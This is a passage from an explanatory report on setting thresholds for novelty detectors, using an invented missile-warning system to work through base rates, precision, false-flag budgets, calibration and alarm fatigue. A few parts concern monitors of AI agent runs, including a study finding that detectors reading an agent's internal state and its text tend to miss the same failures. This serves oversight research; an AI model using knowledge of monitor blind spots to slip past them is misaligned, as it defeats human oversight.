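The stricter threshold catches fewer failures but has better precision at both failure rates, as expected from Axelsson's argument. Even so, nine flags in ten are false when 1% of runs fail. The paper recommends using the monitor to rank runs for human review rather than replace it.

### If nobody knows the base rate

All of this requires a base rate, and one objection is that unfamiliar inputs don't have a knowable one, because nobody can count the kinds of event that have not happened yet. Axelsson called the base rates in the intrusion example subjective, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes probabilities in nuclear warning as "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence.

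The objection is right about single figures. The invented system's 8% precision is no more certain than the ten unfamiliar events a year used to calculate it. A planner can instead try a range, say from one to 100 unfamiliar events a year. At a 1% false-flag rate, precision then runs from 0.9% to 48%, which is too wide a range for the crew to judge how much weight to give one flag.

Across the whole range, however, the crew receives about 100 false flags a year, and most flags are false. Most would still be false until unfamiliar events made up about 1.1% of all events. Each flag multiplies the odds that the event is unfamiliar by 90, whatever the odds were before. Lowering the false-flag rate without changing the detection rate always improves precision.

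The detection rate is also uncertain, but that matters less. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar event would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/*f*, or 100 here. With ten unfamiliar events a year, its precision would be only 9.1%.

A crew can also narrow the range by investigating its flags and recording what they turn out to be. Confirmed cases are much more informative than the number of flags alone, because chance moves the yearly count of false flags up or down by about ten, as much as the nine real ones add. If a crew investigates every flag for a year and finds no unfamiliar event, it can be 95% confident that the detector raises at most three real flags a year on average over the long run. At a 90% detection rate, that means at most 3.3 unfamiliar events a year.

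This method covers only peacetime novelty that the detector can catch, such as new commercial rockets and aging sensors. It can't give a base rate for a surprise attack with a new weapon. *WHAT ARE THE ODDS* (2013), which is about the probability of nuclear war, argues that classical statistics are inadequate for events with so little data and uses Bayesian reasoning instead. This makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to choose a starting probability, and the estimate should include a range.

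### Unfamiliar events and wrong labels

What matters most to the crew is the chance that a flagged event has a wrong label, which differs from precision.

Part of the difference comes from how detectors work. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the best possible score for an input is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable that exact input is among unfamiliar data compared with familiar data. Engineers can't compute this ratio without knowing what the unfamiliar data will look like. Many detectors instead test whether an input produces an unusual pattern inside the classifier or a low-confidence answer, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out, but an unfamiliar input may produce neither.

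Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar pictures. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a detector that flagged every unfamiliar picture and no familiar ones. In half of the tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors.

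The perfect detector flagged many altered pictures of familiar objects that the classifier labelled correctly. At one level of added brightness, for example, the classifier still got 80% of the pictures right. If a detector had flagged every one of those pictures as unfamiliar, only one flag in five would have coincided with an error.

Each of those tests paired a familiar image collection with an unfamiliar one. In peacetime, unfamiliar inputs are much rarer, so a much larger share of the errors falls on familiar ones. Suppose the classifier in the invented system mislabels 3 of the 10 unfamiliar events and 1% of the familiar ones. It makes about 103 errors a year, and a perfect novelty detector would catch only the three on unfamiliar events.

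The actual detector flags 9 unfamiliar events, of which 2.7 on average have wrong labels, and 100 familiar events, of which about one has a wrong label. The chance that a flagged event has a wrong label is therefore 3.7 in 109, or 3.4%, less than half the chance that it is unfamiliar.

That estimate assumes the classifier is as accurate on flagged familiar events as on unflagged ones. It may well be less accurate, since falsely flagged events usually lie near the edge of the training data. Guérin and colleagues found that the training pictures their classifier got wrong were often outliers. If the classifier mislabelled 5% of the falsely flagged events, it would produce five wrong labels a year among them, more than among the correctly flagged events. A crew that logs flags should therefore record separately whether the event was unfamiliar and whether its label was wrong.

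### Adding a second check

A second check can raise precision a great deal. When two checks make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after both = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

Suppose the crew compares each flagged event with radar data, and this check confirms 80% of unfamiliar events but only 5% of familiar ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. On average, it would confirm 7.2 of the year's 9 correct flags and 5 of the 100 false ones, raising precision from 8% to 59%. It would also fail to confirm 1.8 unfamiliar events a year, which the crew would miss if it dropped unconfirmed flags.

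Missile warning crews have long worked this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes how the NORAD command director immediately contacted sensor sites around the world after a detected launch.

The multiplication fails when both checks can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the second check is another detector reading the same infrared data. A fire that burns unusually hot may trip both. If the second detector confirms 8 of the 9 correct flags but also 60 of the 100 false ones, precision rises only to 12%. Multiplying the ratios engineers measured for each detector alone would give a much higher figure, and the crew would trust the flags far too much.

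In the agent study, Naagarajan and Streif compared a detector that reads the agent's internal state with one that reads the text it produces. Of 144 failures, the first missed 64 and the second missed 54. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 24 failures. They both missed 36, so they tended to miss the same failures even though they read different data.

Combining detectors can lower precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studied software that spots AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector alone would have a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several would have 13% because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

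Nuclear warning is also vulnerable to a single fault that produces several false reports at once. A 1987 analysis by Carter, summarized by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), held that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they share a failure mode. According to the Arms Control Association, one NORAD false alarm began when software simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning system. Any display fed by that system could have shown the same imaginary missiles.

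### What changes in a crisis

In a crisis, it is reasonable to consider an attack more likely before looking at any sensor, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give that suspicion.

The *Appendix and Supplement* to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the analyst Bruce Blair on how NORAD weighed evidence. By his account, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a period of high tension, strategic intelligence could already supply one of the two, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could supply the other.

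A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem with counting indications this way. Suppose the odds of an attack in a given hour are 1 to 10 million in peacetime and 1 to 10,000 in a crisis, and that a satellite alarm is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. The alarm raises the odds to 1 to 10,000 in peacetime and to 1 to 10 in a crisis, which is a probability of about 9%. An alarm in the crisis would satisfy the two-source rule but would most likely be false.

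The 9% is also far too high to ignore, so a crisis justifies taking the same alarm more seriously. But the calculation assumes that the intelligence and the sensor reading are independent evidence. If operators read an ambiguous infrared signal as a missile because they have heard that war is near, they count the intelligence twice.

A crisis also changes what a novelty flag means, and it could raise or lower precision. If new weapons and jamming make unfamiliar events ten times more common, the invented detector's precision rises from 8% to 48%. If the disturbed conditions also raise the false-flag rate from 1% to 5%, precision rises only to 15%.

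The ratio of 90 compares unfamiliar events with familiar ones, so in neither case does it measure how strongly a flag indicates an attack. An attack with well-known missiles might raise no flags at all. According to Blair, NORAD worried about sabotage and would count the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. A failing sensor can also produce a burst of novelty flags, and a crew that treated those flags the same way would mistake a hardware fault for evidence of attack.

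### When a flag is worth checking

A flag is useful even when precision is low. A crew that checks its 109 flags each year finds nine unfamiliar events, whereas checking 109 randomly chosen events a year would turn up about one every nine years.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost. The crew should investigate when

probability that the flag is right × loss avoided > cost of looking

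A flag should count as "right" when it points to whatever causes the loss. If the loss comes from a wrong label, the relevant figure for the invented system is 3.4%, not 8%. Suppose an uncaught wrong label leads to ten hours of later work, and a check that would catch it takes ten minutes. Checking a flag then saves an average of 3.4% of 600 minutes, or about 20 minutes, so the check is worth making even though it will find nothing 29 times out of 30. Over a year, the crew spends 18 hours on checks and avoids about 37 hours of later work.

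A full 90-minute investigation is justified only if the chance of a wrong label is at least 15%, so a flag alone isn't enough. If the radar check from the earlier example confirms that the event is unfamiliar, that chance rises to about 18%, which is enough. The crew should do quick checks first and use the results to decide which events get the longer ones.

In missile warning, the possible loss is so large that a simple reading of the rule would justify checking every event, flagged or not. No crew has time for that, so the rule has to account for the other work each check would displace. The rule also covers only the decision to check. Passing on a false warning can be disastrous, so a probability that justifies a check may be far too low to justify an alert.

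Blum and Paté-Cornell's model assigns a penalty to every alert, true or false, and another to missing an attack. An analyst can wait for more evidence as long as enough time remains to respond. In their Pearl Harbor example, each possible attack had a low probability, but the consequences were serious enough that this kind of reasoning might have helped the decision makers.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a similar approach to computer break-ins. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring all of them makes the detector pointless, so the paper calculates how long to wait before acting. In its simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than common alternatives, including acting on the Bayesian probability alone.

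A missile warning crew may have only minutes, so the most useful checks are ones that software can finish in seconds, such as comparing the event's position with a map of known fires or its time with a list of announced space launches.

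## Setting the threshold and testing it

A planner can set the threshold by deciding how many flags the crew has time to investigate properly and working backward from that number, the flag budget. Suppose the budget leaves room for twelve false flags a year on top of the few real ones. (Twelve is only an example. Industrial control rooms are a better guide to what crews can bear.) Then

required false-flag rate = false flags allowed a year / familiar inputs a year

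For the event-level version of the invented system, this is 12/9,990, or about 0.12%. For the scan-level version, it is 12/3,153,600, or 3.8 in a million.

Some planners will prefer to limit the chance of a false flag on a single shift. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper published in 1993, give the conversion:

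rate per input = −ln(1 − chance of at least one in the period) / inputs in the period

A 12-hour shift has 4,320 scans, so a 1% chance of a false flag per shift requires a false-flag rate of 2.3 per million scans, or about seven false flags a year.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes false flags, but it also removes some real ones. Suppose that cutting the false flags from 100 a year to 12 lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%:

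| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | 1% | 0.12% |
| False flags a year | 100 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar events flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar events missed, out of 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Precision | 8% | 33% |

The crew will notice that one flag in three is now correct, but not that four of the ten unfamiliar events pass without a flag.

As before, we assume that a check takes ten minutes and that each wrong label nobody catches leads to ten hours of later work. The stricter threshold saves 91 checks a year, or about 15 hours, but it lets through about 1.8 more wrong labels, which add about 18 hours of work. The looser threshold therefore takes slightly less time overall, provided that the crew checks the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. The main reason to choose the stricter threshold is the suspicion that the crew will check later flags less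 carefully.

Detectors differ greatly in how much detection they lose when the threshold is raised to reduce false flags. In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) tightened the target false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% on seven public data sets. Detection fell from 99% to 96% on space shuttle telemetry, from 34% to 20% on mammography data and from 19% to 1% on pen-written digits. The loss is small when the novelties score far above everything familiar, and nearly total when they score just above the old threshold. Engineers can measure this loss only with examples of novelties, so a buyer should ask which kinds the supplier tested and what the detection rate was at the threshold the crew will use.

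### How long a test has to run

To prove a false-flag rate, a supplier has to run the detector on clean data, meaning data in which every input is familiar. By the earlier formula for waiting times, a detector that raises *r* independent false flags a year has a chance of e^−*rT* of raising none in *T* years, which drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A test of *T* years without a flag therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

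3 / *T* a year

Showing that a system raises at most one false flag a year takes three years without a flag. Showing that it raises at most one in ten years takes thirty years without a flag, while a limit of twelve a year takes only three months.

A test that allows no flags at all will also reject many good detectors. One that raises six false flags a year, half the budget, has only a 22% chance of getting through three months in silence. A longer test that tolerates a few flags is fairer:

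| False flags during the test | Length needed to show at most 12 a year | Length needed to show at most 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 4.7 months | 4.7 years |
| 3 | 7.8 months | 7.8 years |
| 6 | 11.8 months | 11.8 years |
| 10 | 17.0 months | 17.0 years |

A detector passes a one-year test if it raises no more than six flags. One that averages six a year passes 61% of the time, and one that averages four passes 89% of the time. Engineers who promise no more than twelve flags a year should therefore design for about four.

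Testers can save time by replaying recorded data much faster than real time and by running several copies of the software at once. Butler and Finelli considered both shortcuts for flight software that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. A novelty detector has a far easier target, but the recording still has to contain thirty years of independent clean data from sensors like the current ones. Thirty satellites that watch the same fires for a year don't provide that. Someone also has to confirm that each flagged input was familiar, which faster replay doesn't speed up.

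If engineers raise the threshold and restart the test after every flag, even a poor detector can eventually pass. Suppose a detector raises twelve false flags a year and the engineers' changes make no difference. They will still get their three months without a flag after about 19 months on average. Littlewood and Wright, of City University in London, studied the same situation in safety-critical software, where a failure ends one test and the testers must decide how long the next should be. A test plan should fix the threshold and the length of the test in advance, and the report should include every attempt.

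The 3/*T* bound also assumes independent flags, but they tend to come in bunches. Suppose the detector flags either all 360 scans of an hour-long fire or none. A year without a flag then rules out more than three such fires a year, but three fires could bring 1,080 flags. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* expresses this as an effective sample size. If inputs arrive in independent blocks of up to *L*, then *n* inputs may carry only as much information as *n*/*L* independent ones. With hour-long blocks, a year's 3.15 million scans could be worth as few as 8,760 independent ones.

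For some risks, the conditions and events a test covers matter far more than how many years it runs. Engineers learn little about fires from a test that skips the dry season. For bursts after software updates, they would need to see 29 updates without a burst to show with 95% confidence that at most one in ten causes one.

### Setting the threshold from recorded scores

The simplest method, used in the missile example, is to take an empirical quantile of the scores for familiar inputs that the engineers kept out of training. With one year of events and a budget of twelve, the threshold is the twelfth-highest score. The method assumes that future familiar inputs will resemble the recorded ones.

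Even if they do, the threshold depends on which events happened to occur that year. If scores are independent, setting the threshold at the twelfth-highest score gives a long-run average of between 7 and 18 false flags a year in nine cases out of ten. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows that this kind of error doesn't average out as more inputs arrive. A threshold that starts too low by chance stays too low until someone resets it.

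Engineers can allow for chance variation in the false-flag rate by setting the threshold at a higher score. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) does this with the beta distribution, which describes how much the true rate can vary for a threshold of a given rank. In the example, setting the threshold at the seventh-highest score gives an average of seven false flags a year, with 95% confidence of at most twelve. Using the highest score lowers the average to one and the 95% limit to three. Mittag and colleagues used the highest clean score as the threshold for one of their lunar-lander detectors, but note that they didn't tune this cautious rule for fast or complete detection.

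A conformal p-value turns the same ranking into a number for each new input. If *n* is the number of recorded, or calibration, scores,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector raises a flag when p is no higher than the desired false-flag rate. Deng and Fu (2026) explain in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. It requires only exchangeability, which means that a new familiar score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, so the set they actually have may give a higher false-flag rate.

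The "1 +" in the formula keeps p above zero, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes. The lowest possible p is 1/(*n* + 1), and if that is higher than the desired rate, the detector can never raise a flag. A budget of twelve false flags a year requires at least 832 calibration events or 262,799 scans, which is a month of data either way. A detector with less data would pass every test for false flags because it can't flag anything.

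A month of calibration data is the bare minimum. According to *Beyond Validity* (2026), the important quantity is the expected number of calibration scores in the relevant tail, which is the total number of scores, *n*, times the desired rate. After one month that expected number is about one, so a single extreme event determines the threshold.

Deng and Fu also examine randomizing the p-values to get around the floor. With 99 calibration scores, the floor is 1%, and an input that scores above all 99 would receive a random value between 0 and 1%. At a desired rate of 0.12%, the detector would flag about 12% of such inputs. This keeps false flags within the desired rate, but the detector would miss about 88% of novelties, however extreme they are. Deng and Fu conclude that randomizing doesn't generally replace a larger sample. They also show that giving the smallest random values to the highest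 scores breaks the guarantee on false flags.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare high values, offers thresholds for rates that the recorded data are too few to show directly. *FourStat* (2026), which presents a detector for time series, describes the usual "peaks over threshold" method:

1. Choose a starting cutoff *u* that a small share of familiar scores exceed, for example 2%.
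2. Record how far each of those scores lies above *u*.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. This is a curve with a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means that the tail thins out more slowly.
4. Extend the curve until only the desired share *f* of all scores lies beyond it.

The last step gives

threshold = *u* + (σ/ξ) × ((*f* / share above *u*)^−ξ − 1)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 recorded scores exceed 1.3, and the fit gives σ = 0.28 and ξ = 0.1. The threshold for a 1% rate is then 1.5, the value used for the missile example at the start. For 0.12% it is 2.2, and for the scan-level rate of 3.8 in a million it is 5.1. The falling satellite's score of 6.6 exceeds all three.

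If the fit gives ξ = 0.2 instead, the first two thresholds hardly change, but the third rises to 7.7 and the detector misses the satellite. With only 200 excesses, chance can easily shift the fitted shape by that much in either direction. If the true shape is 0.2 but the engineers set the threshold at 5.1, they will get about 90 false flags a year instead of 12.

Asadi compared the target rates with the rates that extreme value thresholds achieved on fresh data. The last column applies the results to the invented system, where the plan allows for ten false flags a year.

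| Data set | Measurements per input | Achieved at a 1% target | Achieved at a 0.1% target | False flags a year if 10 were planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Mail traffic | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 16 |
| Space shuttle telemetry | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 9 |
| Pen-written digits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 16 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 38 |
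| Scanned digits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 121 |

The method works tolerably with up to 16 measurements but badly with 64. Asadi attributes the poor results to the model that produces the scores, because it describes familiar data poorly when there are many measurements. The experiment did not cover rates too low for the recorded data to show, although engineers need the method most for those rates.

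*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore calls such a threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The choice of cutoff adds more uncertainty. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) warns that some standard tests of whether the curve fits are valid only for unrounded data, and that correlation between successive values weakens them further. Scores from a digital sensor are likely to be both rounded and correlated. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a safety margin by using a confidence interval for the tail instead of the best estimate. This erred on the safe side on average, but the results were unstable when the level lay more than a hundred times beyond what the calibration data could support.

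*FourStat* also describes a variant that uses only the highest score in each block of time. With blocks of one day, an hour-long fire counts once instead of 360 times. If the crew can handle a whole day's flags on one fire as a single job, the planner can budget for twelve days with flags a year instead of twelve flags. The threshold is then the twelfth-highest of 365 daily maximums, so even the scan-level system needs no extrapolation.

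### Detecting gradual change

A threshold on single inputs can miss an aging sensor, because each score may rise only slightly. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these small rises. After each input,

new sum = max(0, old sum + score − usual average − slack)

The slack is a small allowance that pulls the sum back to zero while nothing is wrong. Suppose familiar events score 0.5 on average, the slack is 0.2, and the alarm goes off at 8. If aging raises the average score to 0.9, the sum grows by 0.2 per event and reaches 8 after about 40 events, or a day and a half, even if no single event scores above 1.5. The falling satellite would add only 5.9 and might not set off the alarm. Mittag and colleagues describe CUSUM as suited to sustained changes and weaker on brief ones, so a warning system needs both CUSUM and the ordinary threshold.

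Engineers usually state a CUSUM's false alarm rate as an average run length, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. An average run length of ten years means roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in any one year. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, point out that a false alarm can still be certain to happen eventually.

They use a test martingale, which limits the chance of any false alarm ever. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score will rank high or low among a set of reference scores. In the simplest version, each bet multiplies the money by

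1 + η × (*p* − ½)

where *p* is the share of reference scores below the new one and η is the size of the bet. While nothing has changed, *p* averages ½ and the gambler gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality says that the chance of such a fair game ever reaching 1/α times the starting money is at most α. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. If a sensor change made every event outrank 70% of the reference scores, a bet of η = 1 would multiply the money by 1.2 each time and reach 20 after 17 events. (The reference scores are only a sample, so Liu and colleagues also charge each bet a small tax to cover the sampling error.)

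The guarantee makes detection slower after a long quiet period. A gambler who keeps making the same bet loses money throughout that period, and the longer it lasts, the longer the money takes to win back. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among bets that begin at different times, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. They prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth. In their experiments, after 4,000 (11 hours of scans, or five months of events) to 8,000 quiet inputs, the new method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier methods.

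The reference scores should stay fixed. If the detector keeps adding new scores to them, the scores after a change soon make later ones look normal. But a fixed set has a side effect, which Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out exactly. A set of *n* reference scores divides the scale into *n* + 1 slots, and the chance that new score number *t* falls into a given slot is

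(1 + earlier new scores in that slot) / (*n* + *t*)

With nine reference scores, the first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the second has a 2 in 11 chance, because the highest reference score was probably low. An ordinary threshold behaves the same way, so early false flags make later ones more likely even when the inputs are independent. Kuang and Xia's gambler bets against these exact chances. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed reference set limits how well any method of this kind can detect a change, however long it runs.

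All these guarantees assume that the familiar inputs don't change. The first dry season could set off the alarm because the stream has changed, even though nothing is wrong. Engineers can avoid some of these alarms by keeping separate reference scores for each season.

### Correcting for repeated tests

The simplest correction for repeated tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the allowed chance of any false flag by the number of tests. It holds even when the tests are dependent, but it is far too strict for a long stream. Keeping that chance at 5% over a year of scans would require a false-flag rate of 1.6 in 100 million per scan. At that rate, a conformal detector would need 20 years of calibration scans before it could raise any flag.

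In a July 2026 experiment, Singh tested five detectors over 30 simulated days. When batches were small, the population stability index raised a false alarm on nearly every day. With 50 records a day, adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new data from old, raised false alarms on three days, and the other three detectors did so on fewer than one on average. But a detector with few false alarms could still miss changes in the data. When Singh shifted the ages in the records by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught up to 90% of the affected days and adversarial validation at most 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which had among the fewest false alarms, caught almost none.

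Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, with some loss of sensitivity. The detailed counts contradict the claim about false alarms, since every detector with a corrected version has exactly the same number with and without the correction. Perhaps the uncorrected runs already included a correction. The paper also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, when it is 0.0036. Some loss of sensitivity is to be expected, because a stricter threshold can never catch more, but the experiment is poor evidence of how large the loss is.

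A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among all flags. Deng and Fu describe the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values in a batch of *m* inputs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. With 100 calibration scores, 27 events a day and α = 10%, the floor on p-values means the procedure can flag three or more events together but never one or two.

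A detector with a 10% false discovery rate can have a precision far below 90%, which planners can easily miss. The rate is the share of flags that are false, averaged over batches, and a batch without flags counts as zero. If each batch is one day, any flag on a peacetime day with no unfamiliar events makes that day's share 100%, so the procedure can raise false flags on up to 10% of such days, or about 36 days a year. With that many false flags, precision is at most 20% even if the detector also catches nine real novelties in the year.

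Online methods decide on each input as it arrives. In one family, called alpha-investing, the detector starts with an allowance of error, uses a little on every input, and regains some with every flag. During a long peace, the allowance can run so low that the detector flags hardly anything. During a barrage, a run of flags can raise the allowance so much that the detector starts flagging inputs on weak evidence. *e-GAI* (2025) builds such a rule from e-values, which measure evidence in the same way as the gambler's money. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) uses feedback on earlier decisions, which a crew that investigates its flags could supply. For a crew with a fixed amount of time, a simple budget of flags per year is easier to plan with and to check.

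### Recalibrating over the years

After a sensor or software change, the old calibration scores may no longer describe familiar inputs. The event-level system then needs at least a month of new data before a conformal threshold can work, and about three months without a flag to confirm a budget of twelve flags a year. With one major update a year, the crew would work with an unconfirmed threshold for a quarter of the time. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by running the new software alongside the old on the same data before the switch.

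For slower changes, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives calibration scores unequal weights, for example to allow for drift over time, and derives a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds even when familiar inputs change. But giving recent scores more weight means the threshold depends on fewer scores. If only the last month counts, the threshold again depends on about one extreme event.

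*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) recalculates an extreme value threshold in each time window. It fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 excesses, and limits each change in the threshold to 5%. The limit prevents sudden jumps, but a threshold that rises by 5% every window doubles in 15 windows, so the detector may gradually stop flagging a failing sensor. Operators should compare the current threshold with the last one a person approved, as well as with the previous window's.

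New rockets need different treatment. A commercial rocket that flies 20 times a year could exceed the whole budget for false flags by itself. Once the crew has identified it, engineers can add its launches to the training and calibration data so that the classifier learns to recognize it. A missile with a similar plume may then no longer raise a flag, so before using the retrained classifier, engineers should test whether it can tell the two apart.

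### Detectors that corrupt their own reference data

Some detectors update their reference data from the unlabeled live stream. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows how this can ruin them. One common design keeps a collection of supposedly novel examples and adds a fixed share of each batch to it, choosing the inputs that look most novel. In the invented system, a detector that added 5% of events would add 500 a year. At most 10 of them could be unfamiliar, so at least 98% of the entries would be wrong.

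The wrong entries then attract more. A familiar event that resembles them gets a higher score and is more likely to enter the collection itself. Across 96 combinations of models and data, the study found that

share of new entries that are wrong ≈ 0.05 + 0.945 × share already wrong

The two shares are equal at 0.05/(1 − 0.945), or about 91%, so even a collection that starts out clean drifts toward that level. In the study, more than 90% of entries were wrong. The damage was worst when novel inputs were rare and came in bursts, as they might in peacetime. In that setting, with 1% of inputs novel, all 96 combinations became worse at telling novel inputs from familiar ones. The number of flags also fell almost to zero in this design, which a crew could easily mistake for good news.

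The proposed remedy is to judge every candidate against a reserve of familiar data that the detector never updates, so that wrong entries can't help others get in. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. Even with this protection, the collection didn't improve detection, so a warning system would lose little by leaving it out. The experiments used images, text and documents, so the figures may not carry over to infrared data, but the feedback can arise in any detector that learns from its own unchecked decisions.

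A frozen reserve still goes out of date, and in the same study this raised false flags to 1.94 times the planned rate. The study's second proposal resets only the threshold. It estimates an upper limit on the share of novelties in the current stream and sets a stricter threshold to allow for them. In all 1,695 test runs with substantial drift, the false-flag rate stayed below the 10% limit and averaged 4.2%. In the median run, the method caught about 67% of the novelties that a detector calibrated on correctly labelled data would have caught.

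Some loss is unavoidable without labels. An aging sensor that gives more familiar events high scores can produce exactly the same data as an arrival of novelties with such scores. If the false-flag rate must stay below α in the first case, the study proves, no method can be sure of catching more than

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the novelties in the second, where π is their share of the stream. For the invented system, with α = 0.12% and π = 0.1%, that is about 55%. This is a worst case, and novelties that score far above familiar events are easier to catch.

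The crew's investigations can supply the missing labels. But investigating only flagged events won't show what the detector misses, so the crew should also check a small random sample of events that raised no flag.

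## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

Crews may come to check later flags less carefully. Psychologists have studied this problem in other settings and call it the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond to later ones slowly or not at all. In most of their experiments, students work with an unreliable alarm while doing another task. The results are less bleak than Axelsson's prediction that an officer whose alarms were mostly false would learn to ignore them all.

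### Losing faith in an alarm

The best-known early work is Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments on how a false alarm damages the credibility of the next warning. In the simplest experiments, Breznitz warned people of something unpleasant, called it off, and measured how much fear the next warning caused. Later experiments varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, gave people a chance to protect themselves, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why the alarm had been false. Breznitz found that the loss of credibility was strong and reliable. But people can act on a warning without fearing it, so an officer who feels calm at the twentieth flag may still open the radar data.

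*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured how often 138 students responded to alarms while working on other tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed the response rate only modestly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reported the same 90/10 split.

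Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 30% of alarms are true and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Ignoring every alarm is right 70% of the time, while answering 30% of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A crew that matched the 8% precision of the invented system would check about nine of its 109 flags a year. If it picked them at random, it would find, on average, fewer than one of the nine unfamiliar events.

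People also match probabilities in gambling tasks. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* found that they did so in experiments with real money, even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. When someone described the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many of the matchers agreed that it was better. Matchers also scored lower than other participants on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Matching therefore looks like an intuition that people can overrule if they stop to think, which makes it less worrying than a settled distrust of the alarm.

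Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for accurate tracking and for quick responses. Responses were fast when precision (the share of warnings that were true) was high and mostly slow when it was low. At levels in between, the responses split into a fast group and a slow group. The shift came at fairly low precision, with mostly fast responses at 39% and mostly slow ones at 25%.

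Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses on offer. If three warnings in four are false and tracking also pays, it makes sense to finish a tracking correction before looking at the warning. A slow response therefore does not by itself show that an operator has become careless.

### What changes when people can check

In many early experiments, participants had to decide whether to believe an alarm without being able to check it. But a missile warning crew can usually compare a flagged event with other data. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much being able to check an alarm matters in four experiments with 256 students.

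The students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and the students decided whether to send each one back for rework. Meanwhile, they ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. The alarm went off for 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers so that the alarm's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Each student worked at only one of these levels. The students had practiced with the alarm and then seen its true error rates.

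| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other work | Main response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One task | Ignored about 84% of alarms by the second half |
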